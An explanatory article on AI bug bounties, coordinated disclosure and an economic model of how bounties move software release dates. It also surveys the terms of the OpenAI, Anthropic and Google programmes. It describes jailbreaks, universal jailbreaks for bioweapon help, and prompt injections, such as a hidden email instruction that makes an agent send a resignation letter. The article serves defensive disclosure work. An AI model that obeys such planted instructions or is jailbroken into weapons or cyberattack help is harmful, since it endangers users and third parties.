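# Bug Bounties for Frontier AI Models and the Timing of Model Releases

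## What is a bug bounty, and what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model?

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who find a flaw in a product and report it under the owner's rules. Some companies run their own bounties, while others hire a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to take in the reports and handle the rewards. In the unpaid version, called a vulnerability disclosure programme, a company agrees to accept reports and usually promises not to sue the people who send them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 40% ran a paid bounty, about 16% ran an unpaid programme, and 36% gave outsiders no public channel for reporting a flaw.

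Several companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, offer bug bounties. Bounties fit their products imperfectly, because a chatbot is partly ordinary software, with accounts, databases and web pages, and partly a model whose behaviour no programmer wrote line by line. Bounties developed around ordinary software and are easiest to understand in that setting.

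### One bug, from discovery to publication

In 2022 a security researcher forgot the PIN of a SIM card, reset it, and noticed that the phone then accepted a fingerprint when it should have required a passcode. Further testing revealed a much more serious flaw that let anyone holding a locked Google Pixel phone open it without the owner's PIN or fingerprint. The researcher, xdavidhu, gives a full account of what happened next in *Accidental $70k Google Pixel Lock Screen Bypass* (2022).

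The private report to Google gave five steps for reproducing the fault. Google's Android team triaged it within 37 minutes. Triage means checking incoming reports, removing duplicates and ranking the rest by severity. After a month of silence, Google sent an automated email marking the report as a duplicate, because another researcher had reported the same bug earlier. Duplicates earn nothing, so a reward that might have reached $100,000 dropped to zero.

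About three months after the report, xdavidhu installed the September security update and could still unlock the phone. The researcher then demonstrated the bug at Google's office and set 15 October as the date for publishing it. Google moved its planned fix from December to November. It also made an exception and paid $70,000 because the second report had prompted its engineers to start work. xdavidhu let the deadline pass, judging the flaw too dangerous to publish while phones were still vulnerable. Google released the patch, a software update that removes the fault, on 5 November, and the public write-up appeared a few days later.

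A Pixel phone stacks its security screens. When one component finished its job, it sent a command to dismiss whichever screen was on top, but by then another component had sometimes put the fingerprint screen there. Google's engineers rewrote the command so that it has to specify the kind of screen to dismiss. This took changes to more files than xdavidhu had expected, but the fault was in a specific place in the code, and the engineers could remove it once they had found it.

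### What each side gets

Google got a working description of the fault for the $70,000, and the finder kept quiet until the patch was ready. Someone who finds a serious flaw can instead publish it at once, which brings attention but leaves every user exposed, or sell it. Aite-Novarica's *The Bug Bounty Hunter and the New Zero-Day Exploit Economy* describes Crowdfense, a broker in the United Arab Emirates that offered up to $3 million for flaws in phone and computer operating systems and planned to sell them to government agencies without telling the manufacturers.

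Few bounties can compete with that, and it is doubtful that they convert many sellers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties and Crowdsourcing Security* argues that researchers either are willing to sell on the black market or have morals that prevent it, and that a bounty changes few minds. If so, the money mostly buys effort from people who would have behaved well anyway, which can still be worth paying for. SC Media reported that Gal Nagli, a researcher active on Bugcrowd, said publicly that he would help OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, catch more flaws if it offered a paid bounty. Earlier research that Piao and colleagues review also found that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than in-house security work.

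In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw first reports it privately to the system's owner and publishes it only after a fix or an agreed delay. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describe this as a hard-won compromise between researchers and vendors. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute, which has received reports since 1988, arranged fixes with every affected company and helped publish advisories afterwards. Under the older norms, the finder stayed silent for a few months at most.

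Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) sets out fairly typical duties for people who find flaws and for the company, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic asks finders to report promptly and with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, to go no further into its systems than they need to demonstrate it, to keep no data, and to wait for written notice before publishing. They may not demand payment as a condition of disclosing a flaw. In return, Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, investigate and fix what it can, and work with the finder on when to publish. It also offers safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules.

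How well this protects users depends on whether researchers eventually publish what they found. The Pixel deadline was xdavidhu's only leverage, and it seems to have helped. OpenAI's first bounty, in 2023, removed that leverage by barring researchers from publishing what they had submitted. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, called this "shortsighted" in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, arguing that flaws the company chose not to fix could still be dangerous and that the public should know about them.

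### Three kinds of flaw in an AI product

Some flaws in AI products are ordinary code defects. In December 2024 Sandeep Hodkasia, the founder of a security-testing firm, discovered a bug in Meta's AI chatbot that let one user see another's prompts and generated images. Meta's servers gave each prompt a number but didn't check whether the person requesting that number was allowed to see the content. Meta paid Hodkasia $10,000 and found no sign that anyone had abused the bug, according to a TechCrunch report in the AI Incident Database, *Meta fixes bug that could leak users' AI prompts and generated content* (2025). Meta made a temporary fix four weeks after Hodkasia reported the bug and a full fix after four months, in April 2025, according to Hodkasia's account, *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025).

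The language model had no part in this, and the same missing check on a photo site would have exposed photographs. ChatGPT had a similar failure in March 2023, when a bug in an open-source library let some users see the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* reports that the bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. In both cases, the people at risk were the company's own users, and engineers could correct the code.

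A jailbreak, by contrast, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model does what its developer meant it to refuse. Safeguards are all the measures against misuse: the training that makes a model decline certain requests, the safety classifiers (smaller AI systems that watch requests and answers and block those they judge harmful), the monitoring of accounts, and limits on who gets access. Many jailbreaks are trivial. When OpenAI (2026) announced a bounty for safety problems, it gave the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to use rude language. Others get the model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. In either case, the attacker is the user, who gets what they wanted without breaking into anyone's account. If anyone is harmed, it is usually a third party who may never have used the product.

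Jailbreaks also differ in how many requests they work on. A narrow jailbreak works on one request or a small family of requests. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, so its user does not have to defeat the safeguards again for each question. This makes it far more useful for a long, difficult project that requires many answers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that a narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous by itself if it is aimed at a high-risk field. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that every system it examined was vulnerable to some form of bypass, as UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025) recorded. It is therefore more useful to know how much a given jailbreak unlocks and how hard it was to find than to know only whether a model can be jailbroken.

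Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant "jailbreaking." A prompt injection is a set of instructions, hidden in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model act against its user. The attacker is a third party, neither the user nor the AI, according to OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* describes a case from OpenAI's own security testing in which an attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. Hidden text in the email directs the user's AI agent to send a letter of resignation to the chief executive.

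Prompt injection works because an application typically joins its developer's instructions and outside material into a single prompt, and current language models enforce no security boundary between the two, according to David C in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Like a jailbreak, a prompt injection uses cleverly chosen text to make the model do something its developer did not want, but the person harmed is a customer who did nothing wrong, as with the Meta bug.

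### Why companies first left jailbreaks out

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty on 11 April 2023, three weeks after the ChatGPT leak. Rewards ranged from $200 for minor findings to $20,000 for exceptional ones, and Bugcrowd managed the reports (OpenAI, 2023). According to SC Media, the programme rewarded 14 vulnerabilities on its first day, paying an average of $1,287.50.

These rewards were for security bugs. A researcher who got ChatGPT to write malicious code or explain how to do something harmful would receive nothing. BetaNews' *OpenAI launches bug bounty program to help boost ChatGPT security* reproduces the list of exclusions, which includes jailbreaks, "Getting the model to say bad things to you", and hallucinations, in which a model makes things up. OpenAI wanted people to report such problems through a separate form, without payment. It made an exception only where the model's output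 had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of one of its services.

OpenAI explained that safety issues in models "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often require substantial research. With the Pixel bug, an engineer could find the faulty command, rewrite it and check that the trick no longer worked. A model's tendency to comply with a cleverly worded request can't be traced to a faulty command in the same way, and a fix for one wording may not block the next. A company that paid for each wording could therefore keep paying with no obvious end.

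Other companies set similar limits. Google (2023) accepted reports of prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and altered the victim's account, but excluded jailbreaks in which people produced bad content in their own session. Among the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, all nine that named unauthorised data access accepted reports of it. Ten of the fourteen that named prompt injection accepted reports of that, but only three of the eleven that named jailbreaks accepted those. The companies' reasons for excluding various AI flaws included the lack of demonstrable security impact, the view that the behaviour was to be expected from a language model, and the difficulty of reproducing a result. A model may comply with a prompt once and refuse it the next time, which makes it harder to decide whether the finder has earned the bounty.

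Google also argued that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". This is a weak reason to exclude jailbreaks. Other users of the service are unaffected, but a dangerous jailbreak threatens people outside the session. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking so that they can troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. The point about fixing jailbreaks is harder to answer, but they contest it too, arguing that some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

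AI companies have since partly relaxed this exclusion. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven of them and found that only Anthropic was paying for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI now pays for them too, in a private programme on biological risks described in *GPT‑5.5 Bio Bug Bounty*.

Bug bounties may also affect what a company does before it releases a product. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2025) built an economic model of ordinary software vendors and concluded that bounties can shift a vendor's incentives towards faster and riskier launches. It is far from obvious that this applies to frontier models, where a reported flaw may have no clean patch and may endanger people who aren't customers.

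## Why would a bounty lead a software vendor to release earlier?

A software company with a nearly finished product can keep testing it or start selling it. Another month of testing removes some flaws but postpones revenue and gives competitors time to catch up. A carmaker has strong reasons to keep testing because it would have to repair every faulty car separately, whereas a software company can write one patch and send it to everyone. Economists worked out how the ability to patch after release affects release dates before bug bounties were common, and their results help explain the effect of a bounty.

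### Selling first and fixing later

The model in *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) is based on the cost of writing a patch, which is about the same whether a thousand people use the product or a million. A vendor with a large market can spread that cost over many customers, so it has more reason to release early with extra bugs and fix them later. Makers of physical goods don't get this advantage from a large market.

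They found that a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. A likely reason is that high prices keep a monopolist's market small, so it gains less from each patch than society would. When the 2003 working paper by Arora, Caulkins and Telang added a competitor, the firm whose product customers valued more always entered the market earlier than a monopolist would have. Its product had more bugs at first, but customers could use it sooner and got better support later. So customers don't necessarily lose if a bounty makes a vendor release earlier with more bugs.

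A second line of work dropped the assumption that testing stops at release. *Postrelease Testing and Software Release Policy for Enterprise-Level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) studied custom-built software that the vendor keeps testing after customers start using it. Such a vendor releases earlier and with more undetected bugs than one that stops testing at release, yet it spends less in total and its customers see fewer failures. Customers can see fewer failures even though more bugs ship because a bug does no harm until somebody runs into it, and the testers keep removing bugs in the meantime.

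Roy and Bagchi (2004), in *The Development, Testing, and Release of Software Systems in the Internet Age*, had reached a similar conclusion. In their model, the cheapest plan always keeps the testers working past the release date. They also explained why a vendor shouldn't release as soon as the programmers finish. The company has to repair every bug a customer finds, each one hurts its reputation, and customers are probably slower than professional testers at finding bugs. Customers can still help a good deal. August and Niculescu (2013) quote a 2002 statement by Microsoft's Steve Ballmer that error reporting had helped the company eliminate more than half of all errors in Office XP with one update.

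A bug bounty is another way of testing after release. The testers are outsiders who earn money only when they find a flaw, and they compete with people who want to exploit the same flaws.

### A race to find the flaw

Gal-Or and colleagues model that competition as a two-stage game. The vendor moves first, choosing a release date, *t*, and a bounty, *p*, for a severe flaw (one rated high or critical on the industry's standard scale). Hackers see both choices and then simultaneously decide how hard to search. Gal-Or and colleagues solve the game backwards, first working out how hackers would respond to any date and bounty, then finding the combination that maximizes the vendor's expected profit.

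Two quantities depend on the release date:

- The launch value, *R(t)*, is the revenue from releasing at time *t*. It falls as the vendor waits, and falls faster the longer the delay.
- The residual risk, *K(t)*, is the chance that a severe flaw is still in the product at release. It also falls with time, but more and more slowly, because testers find the easy flaws first and can never be sure they have found the last one.

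After release, *n* expert ethical hackers and *m* malicious hackers look for the severe flaw. Less skilled ethical hackers look only for minor flaws. The vendor's best bounty for a minor flaw is half what the flaw would cost if a user found it. Minor flaws matter little to the argument, so the rest of this explanation leaves them out.

The first hacker to find the severe flaw takes the whole prize. A second ethical report earns nothing, which is why Google at first offered nothing for the Pixel bug. If a malicious hacker gets there first, the vendor learns of the flaw from the attack and fixes it, so nobody else can use it. With *n* + *m* hackers in the race, each starts with an equal chance of winning and improves on it by working harder than the others:

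chance of being first = [1 + own effort − average effort of the rivals] / (*n* + *m*)

Effort is costly, and doubling it quadruples the cost. An ethical hacker who wins gets the bounty *p* plus a gain in reputation, *r*, which might lead to a better job. A malicious hacker gets an illicit gain, *W*, for example a ransom. Balancing the prize against the cost gives the best effort for each:

ethical effort = *K*(*r* + *p*) / [*cₑ*(*n* + *m*)]

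malicious effort = *KW* / [*cₘ*(*n* + *m*)]

Here *cₑ* and *cₘ* measure how costly it is for ethical and malicious hackers to search for severe flaws. Both groups search harder when the product is more likely to contain a flaw, and less hard when more hackers are competing. A higher bounty makes ethical hackers search harder, which raises their combined chance of finding a flaw first and lowers the malicious hackers' combined chance by the same amount.

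In this version, the bounty doesn't affect the malicious hackers' own effort. In an appendix, where effort is measured against rivals as a ratio instead of a difference, a higher bounty also discourages malicious hackers. In a different model, from *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, the most committed attackers may search harder once a bounty exists. Theory therefore doesn't settle how attackers respond. In both models, the bounty improves security overall.

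The two models also differ over whether a severe flaw left in the product is always found. In the model of Gal-Or and colleagues, the two sides' chances of finding it always add up to one, so one side or the other is certain to do so. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* allows for a flaw that nobody finds. Plenty of real flaws presumably go unnoticed for years, so assuming that discovery is certain probably exaggerates what a vendor gains from any kind of search.

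### Two ways in which a bounty saves money

If a malicious hacker finds a flaw first, the vendor suffers a breach loss, *L*, which includes direct losses, fines and damage to its reputation. If an ethical hacker finds it first, a vendor with a bounty pays *p*, while a vendor without one risks the hacker publishing the flaw before a patch is ready. In the model, this costs the vendor *xL*, where *x* is between zero and one because early publication does less harm than an attack.

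A bounty can therefore save the vendor money in two ways. The payment makes it more likely that an ethical hacker finds the flaw first. When that happens, the programme's rules remove the cost *xL* by requiring coordinated disclosure. A vendor could have one of these without the other. Under an unpaid vulnerability disclosure programme, for instance, hackers might still agree to wait for a patch.

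The vendor's best bounty (equation 20 in the published paper) is

*p* = ½[*L* + (*cₑ*/*cₘ*)*W* − *r*] − *cₑ*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1) / (2*mK*)

A vendor should pay more if a breach would cost it more or if attackers stand to gain more. It can pay less if finding a flaw does a lot for a hacker's career, because reputation is then part of the reward. The residual risk, *K*, is in the denominator of the last fraction, so as testing lowers *K*, that fraction grows and the best bounty shrinks. It shrinks because the vendor is buying search effort, which is worth little when there is probably nothing to find.

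If *K* gets low enough, the formula gives a negative number and the vendor shouldn't offer a bounty at all. Lemma 3 of the paper therefore sets limits within which a bounty makes sense. Write *D* for the difference *W*/*cₘ* − *r*/*cₑ*, which compares the attacker's prize with the ethical hacker's reputation gain after allowing for the cost of effort. Write *A* for (*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)/(*mK*). Then *D* has to meet three conditions:

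- *D* > *A* − *L*/*cₑ*, or the best bounty would not be positive.
- *D* < *A* + *L*/*cₑ*, or ethical hackers would have no chance of being first.
- *D* > *L*/*cₑ* − *A*(2*m* + *n*)/*n*, or malicious hackers would have no chance of being first.

Within these limits, a vendor always makes a higher expected profit with a bounty than without one (Proposition 2). The vendor can set the bounty at zero, so it pays one only if it expects to gain. This result ignores the cost of running the programme. The published paper adds a fixed overhead for lawyers, platform fees and staff to check reports, so a vendor adopts a bounty only if the gain exceeds the overhead. That may help explain why, as *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* notes, more than 80% of the Forbes Global 500 companies had no bounty by 2021.

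The payment channel may be weak. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, cite an estimate by Sridhar and Ng, based on more than 3,800 monthly records of HackerOne programmes, that the supply of reports responds only weakly to the size of the bounty. Sridhar and Ng inferred that researchers are motivated mainly by things other than money. In the model, *r* would then be large compared with *p*, so raising the bounty by a tenth would raise an ethical hacker's effort by much less than a tenth, and the programme's rules might matter more than its prizes.

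### Why more testing becomes less valuable

A vendor should keep testing until another week would reduce the launch's value by more than it would reduce expected losses from flaws. According to Proposition 3, a vendor with a bounty reaches this point sooner and so releases earlier.

A bounty reduces the damage a vendor can expect from each flaw that remains at release. Hackers report some flaws for payment that would otherwise have led to a breach, and a hacker who might have published a flaw early now waits. Testing therefore saves the vendor less money, because each flaw it catches would probably have done less damage. Delaying the release still has the same commercial cost, so the vendor stops testing and releases sooner.

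The following calculation, which is this reference's own and uses invented numbers, illustrates the size of the effect. Two ethical experts compete with three malicious hackers, and both cost factors are 2. The breach loss is 30, the attacker's gain is 6, the reputation gain is 2, and early publication costs a fifth as much as a breach (*x* = 0.2). The residual risk is *K(t)* = 0.9*e*^(−*t*/20) and the launch value is *R(t)* = 100 − 0.02*t*², where *t* is in weeks and is at least 1. All sums of money are in the same arbitrary unit.

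Without a bounty, the vendor releases at about week 13.3, when there is still a 46% chance that a severe flaw remains. With the best bounty of about 3.4, it releases at about week 12.2, when that chance is 49%. The chance that an ethical hacker finds a remaining flaw first rises from 34% to 39%.

In the middle column of the table, the vendor pays nothing, but its ethical hackers always wait for a patch (*x* = 0). Comparing this column with the other two separates the effect of the rules from the effect of the money.

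| | No bounty | No bounty, but hackers wait for a patch | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (week) | 13.33 | 12.75 | 12.15 |
| Residual risk at release | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Chance that an ethical hacker is first, if a flaw remains | 34% | 34% | 39% |
| Overall chance that a malicious hacker exploits a severe flaw | 30.3% | 31.3% | 29.8% |
| Expected profit | 86.4 | 87.4 | 87.4 |

Each channel accounts for about half of the shift in the release date, roughly 0.6 weeks, but nearly all of the vendor's extra profit comes from hackers waiting for a patch. The payments add less than 0.1. A company with these numbers would have little financial reason to prefer a paid bounty to an unpaid programme, as long as hackers followed the unpaid programme's rules.

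The example also shows the incentive to stop testing. At week 13.3, another week of testing saves a vendor without a bounty about 0.53, exactly the cost of the delay. It saves a vendor with a bounty only about 0.46, so that vendor should already have released. The best bounty drops from 3.4 at week 12.2 to 2.6 at week 13.3, and after about week 16.6 no bounty is worth paying.

With the bounty, users are slightly safer and get the product a week sooner, even though it ships with more flaws. If the vendor introduced the bounty but kept the old release date, the overall chance of a malicious hacker exploiting a severe flaw would fall from 30.3% to 28.6%. Releasing earlier brings the chance back up to 29.8%, which undoes most of that improvement.

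In the middle column, users face more attacks than before, 31.3% compared with 30.3%. Coordinated disclosure without payment reduces what flaws cost the vendor, so the vendor releases earlier, but it gives ethical hackers no additional reason to search. Users do benefit in that nobody publishes a flaw while they are still exposed to it. Other numbers could lead to a different result, but the example shows that the vendor's profit and its users' safety can move in opposite directions.

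According to the preprint, its conclusions about profit don't settle whether society gains. Customers get new features sooner, but their software is less secure until the patches arrive, and a vendor that controls the disclosure of flaws can leave them unaware of the risk. However, Arora, Caulkins and Telang found that a monopolist releases too late. If a vendor was waiting longer than was best for society, a bounty that brings the date forward could be an improvement. That argument covers only people who use the product, not others whom a flaw might harm.

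### Does the vendor keep looking for flaws itself?

The game assumes that the vendor's only decision about its own search is when to stop and release, and that outsiders do all the searching after that. This is a limitation because large software companies keep their own security teams working on products that are already on sale.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a firm that has one undiscovered flaw in its system. The firm decides whether to offer a bounty, then tries to find the flaw before hackers who would misuse it. The hackers differ in how much they could gain from an attack. A hacker with little to gain will take the bounty instead, so the firm faces one fewer attacker and gains a searcher. The paper calls the first effect attack diversion and the second protection delegation, meaning that the hackers take over part of the firm's protective work.

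This model has no release date, so it can't show that a bounty leads to an earlier launch. It does describe a closely related substitution, in which outside search replaces search that the firm would otherwise have paid for. It also suggests which firms are most likely to make that substitution, since a bounty helps firms that are bad at finding their own flaws or that face many hackers who would rather collect a reward than attack. A firm that is better at searching than the hackers can still gain from a bounty because it avoids some attacks.

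Some of the paper's other results complicate the standard advice to vendors. Promising safe harbour or adopting a policy that reduces duplicate reports can lower the firm's payoff. The bounty and level of effort that the firm chooses can also be inefficient for society, and fines for breaches or subsidies for bounties may make this worse unless regulators combine them carefully. Vendors' and society's interests in a bounty therefore seem to differ somewhat, whether or not the release date changes.

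### How many experts should a vendor invite?

Some bounties are private, which means that only invited researchers can take part. One might expect a vendor to invite as many experts as it can find. Gal-Or and colleagues conclude instead that the best number is always smaller than the number of malicious hackers. Their formula (equation 32) is

*n* = [√(9*m*² − 10*m* + 1) − (*m* − 1)] / 4

For 10 malicious hackers this gives about 5 experts, and for 100 about 50. When *m* is large, the best number of experts is close to *m*/2. A vendor whose product attracts more attackers, such as the maker of a popular web browser, should invite more experts, but still fewer than the number of attackers.

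The proposed explanation is how the prize is divided. Only one hacker can win, so each additional expert lowers the others' chance of being paid, and they put in less effort. A small group of motivated experts may therefore protect the vendor better than a large group in which nobody expects to win. A small group also sends fewer duplicate reports, which saves staff time.

The explanation is plausible, but the formula looks less reliable than the rest of the model. The derivation appears to hold the bounty fixed as the number of experts changes, even though the best bounty falls as the group grows. Letting the bounty adjust reverses the result in at least some cases. In the earlier example, with three malicious hackers and a residual risk of 49%, suppose the breach loss doubles to 60 so that a bounty remains worthwhile for a larger group. By this reference's calculation, the vendor's expected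 cost from severe flaws is then about 16.9 with two experts, 15.3 with three and 13.7 with four, whereas the formula puts the best number of experts between one and two. More experts help because each hacker has some chance of being first even without working harder than the rest, and the vendor gets that chance without paying for it.

Oyama and colleagues extended the model so that experts join only if the expected reward covers the trouble of taking part, and the vendor has to pay to process their reports. They then made participation more burdensome, as platforms have done by requiring working demonstrations or deposits. In their main calculation, the number of experts fell from about 26 to 9. When processing reports cost nothing, the vendor's expected cost rose from 13.1 to 14.3 because malicious hackers faced less competition. At a moderate processing cost, the increase almost disappeared,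 and above a threshold the vendor gained from having fewer experts.

A vendor probably has good reasons to limit its invitations, but the work of reading reports seems to be a stronger reason than the dilution of the prize. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* also finds that more participants can make a bounty less attractive to a firm. It doesn't support a general rule of inviting half as many people as there are attackers, which a vendor could hardly apply anyway because it doesn't know how many people are trying to attack it.

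### When the result weakens

The last version of the paper states the timing result more cautiously than the first. The abstract of the April 2024 preprint said without conditions that vendors with bounties release earlier, with more potential flaws in the product, and the text concluded that such a vendor "will definitely release the software earlier". A 2025 conference abstract by Gal-Or and colleagues still described "accelerated—albeit riskier—software launches".

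In the version published in *Production and Operations Management* in 2026, the authors write that a bounty "conditionally reduces the marginal value of additional pre-release delay". The proposition remains, but it now applies to the baseline model wherever a bounty is feasible, and the authors call the result "intentionally narrow". They recommend using bounties alongside a company's own testing and don't claim that bounties can replace it. This advice is compatible with the proposition, since a vendor can test thoroughly and still stop a little earlier than it would without a bounty.

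Much of the new caution concerns triage. The baseline model counts only successful discoveries, as Oyama and colleagues point out, so it leaves out the work of reading invalid and duplicate reports. AI tools have made it easy to produce worthless reports that look serious, and Bugcrowd cited a 334% increase in its queue over three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports. A vendor that expects to fall behind on its reports can't count on outsiders to catch what its testers missed, so it has less reason to release early.

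Oyama and colleagues assigned a cost to checking reports but held the release date fixed. Their calculations therefore show how checking reports affects the value of a bounty, but not how far it moves the release date. The published version of the original paper finds that higher checking costs make both the bounty and an earlier release less appealing, but it doesn't give the size of either effect.

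Slow patching weakens the result for a different reason. The baseline model assumes that a flaw can't harm the vendor once an ethical hacker has reported it, but if the patch takes months, someone else may find and exploit the flaw in the meantime. Adding a cost for this exposure, as a supplement to the paper does, can cancel the incentive to release early. The bounty may still be profitable, because the vendor is better off if an ethical hacker finds the flaw first.

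AI can speed up patching by helping engineers diagnose a fault and draft a repair, but it also slows them down by adding to the reports they must sort through to find the real ones. According to the paper, complex or regulated products will usually still need human review and further testing before a patch goes out, so faster drafting shortens the period of exposure but doesn't eliminate it. The paper's whole account depends on a valid report leading to a repair that the vendor can safely install, which is much easier to assume for the Pixel lock screen than for a jailbreak.

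The last condition is that the launch value must fall quickly with delay, for instance because a competitor is about to launch or customers need the product by a certain date. If it falls slowly, a vendor gains less from using a bounty to release earlier. In the numerical example, if delay reduces the launch value by only a quarter as much (*R(t)* = 100 − 0.005*t*²), a vendor without a bounty keeps testing until about week 26. By then the residual risk has fallen to 24%, which is too low for any payment to be worthwhile, so no paid bounty affects the release date. By this reasoning, bounties should bring releases forward most in markets where companies are already in a hurry.

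## What do AI companies pay outsiders to find, and on what terms?

AI companies run several bounty programmes, with separate rules for code defects, AI agents that an attacker can hijack, and jailbreaks, whereas the economic model has one bounty for a severe flaw. Almost anyone can report a code defect and earn a reward, as at other software companies. Jailbreak hunters who want to earn money usually have to apply for a place and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), which bars them from telling others what they found.

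The main programmes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in late 2026 had these terms:

| Programme | In scope | Top reward | Who may take part | NDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security | Security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex | $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses | Anyone | The 2023 rules barred publication |
| OpenAI safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, evasion of account bans | $7,500 | Anyone | None announced |
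| OpenAI biology | Universal jailbreaks | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Yes |
| Anthropic biology | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 | Accepted applicants and invited researchers | Yes |
| Anthropic cyber | Jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks | Unpaid | Anyone | No |
| Google AI | Hijacked assistants, leaks of users' data, theft of models | $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Anyone | None announced |

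### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. According to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026), a critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one still earns up to $100,000. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average, and OpenAI also increased awards it had made in the previous 30 days.

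The rest of the $172,000 comes from bonuses. OpenAI pays more for a well-documented report, because a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug. It also pays more to researchers who climb a five-level loyalty scheme, and it plans short campaigns with separate bonuses for people who test newly launched features. These campaigns fit the formula of Gal-Or and colleagues, in which the best bounty rises with the chance that a severe flaw remains, since that chance is presumably highest just after a launch.

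Anthropic does roughly the reverse in its public security bounty. Under the rules it published in May 2026, a flaw in a feature released as a research preview or beta counts as "non-core" for the first month, which presumably means a smaller reward. The rule makes sense if Anthropic's engineers already know about many of the early bugs and don't want to pay for each one. But it also gives outsiders less reason to search during that month, when there are the most bugs to find.

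OpenAI's safety bounty, open to the public since March 2026, covers harms that don't involve a conventional security hole. Many of them concern agents, AI systems that act for a user by browsing the web, sending email or running code. OpenAI pays people who show that an attacker's text can reliably hijack someone's agent and make it leak data or do something harmful. It also pays for ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning, and for ways to evade account bans or controls against automation. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn's report on the launch.

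To qualify for a bounty from OpenAI, a hijacking attack has to work at least half the time. This rule makes reports easier to verify, but it excludes some attacks that could do great damage. A hidden instruction that works on one in ten people's agents falls well short of the threshold, yet sending it to 1,000 people would hijack 100 agents. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the rule far too demanding for a similar reason. The post also quotes programme rules that allow less reliable attacks if their impact is high and the researcher can show that the result wasn't a fluke, so OpenAI may apply the threshold with some flexibility.

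OpenAI's safety bounty excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". The second condition is similar to the reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for excluding jailbreaks, and in its public programmes it still mostly pays for flaws it knows how to fix.

OpenAI's private programme on biological risk is the exception. In July 2026 the company turned a temporary bounty on GPT-5.5 into an ongoing programme and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). The jailbreak has to defeat a biosafety challenge that OpenAI sets in advance; the GPT-5.5 version had five questions. OpenAI may pay smaller sums for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign an NDA. After 27 July only GPT-5.6 was in scope, and OpenAI said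 it would tell participating researchers about any later changes.

### Anthropic's two ways of handling jailbreaks

Anthropic has raised its top reward for a universal jailbreak from $15,000 in August 2024 to $25,000 in May 2025 and later to $35,000, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. The current programme tests the safety classifiers that block help with biological weapons. To win, a researcher has to find a new technique that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions chosen in advance. Researchers can apply or be invited, but they must have relevant experience and sign an NDA.

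The terms are almost the opposite for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne channel for such jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other companies whose models it affects. Anthropic doesn't pay for these reports.

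Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, and directs anyone who finds a jailbreak to an email address. Jailbreaks would probably fit badly with the programme's rule that Anthropic pays a single bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. In May 2026, for example, the company was working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompts in Claude Code, its coding tool, and warned researchers that it would probably close new reports of such bypasses as duplicates. One repair can remove a whole group of flaws in code. Jailbreaks also share a cause in some sense, since each gets at an ability the model already has, but nobody has a single repair for them. A company that applied the rule strictly might never pay for more than one jailbreak.

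### What Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude

Google opened a separate bounty for AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues among the exclusions. A prompt injection can still earn a reward if it causes "rogue actions", the category with the highest reward, because Google pays for the damage an attack does rather than the technique. For example, a researcher could claim a reward for showing that a calendar invitation can make a stranger's assistant act against its user, but not for merely getting an assistant to follow a hidden instruction.

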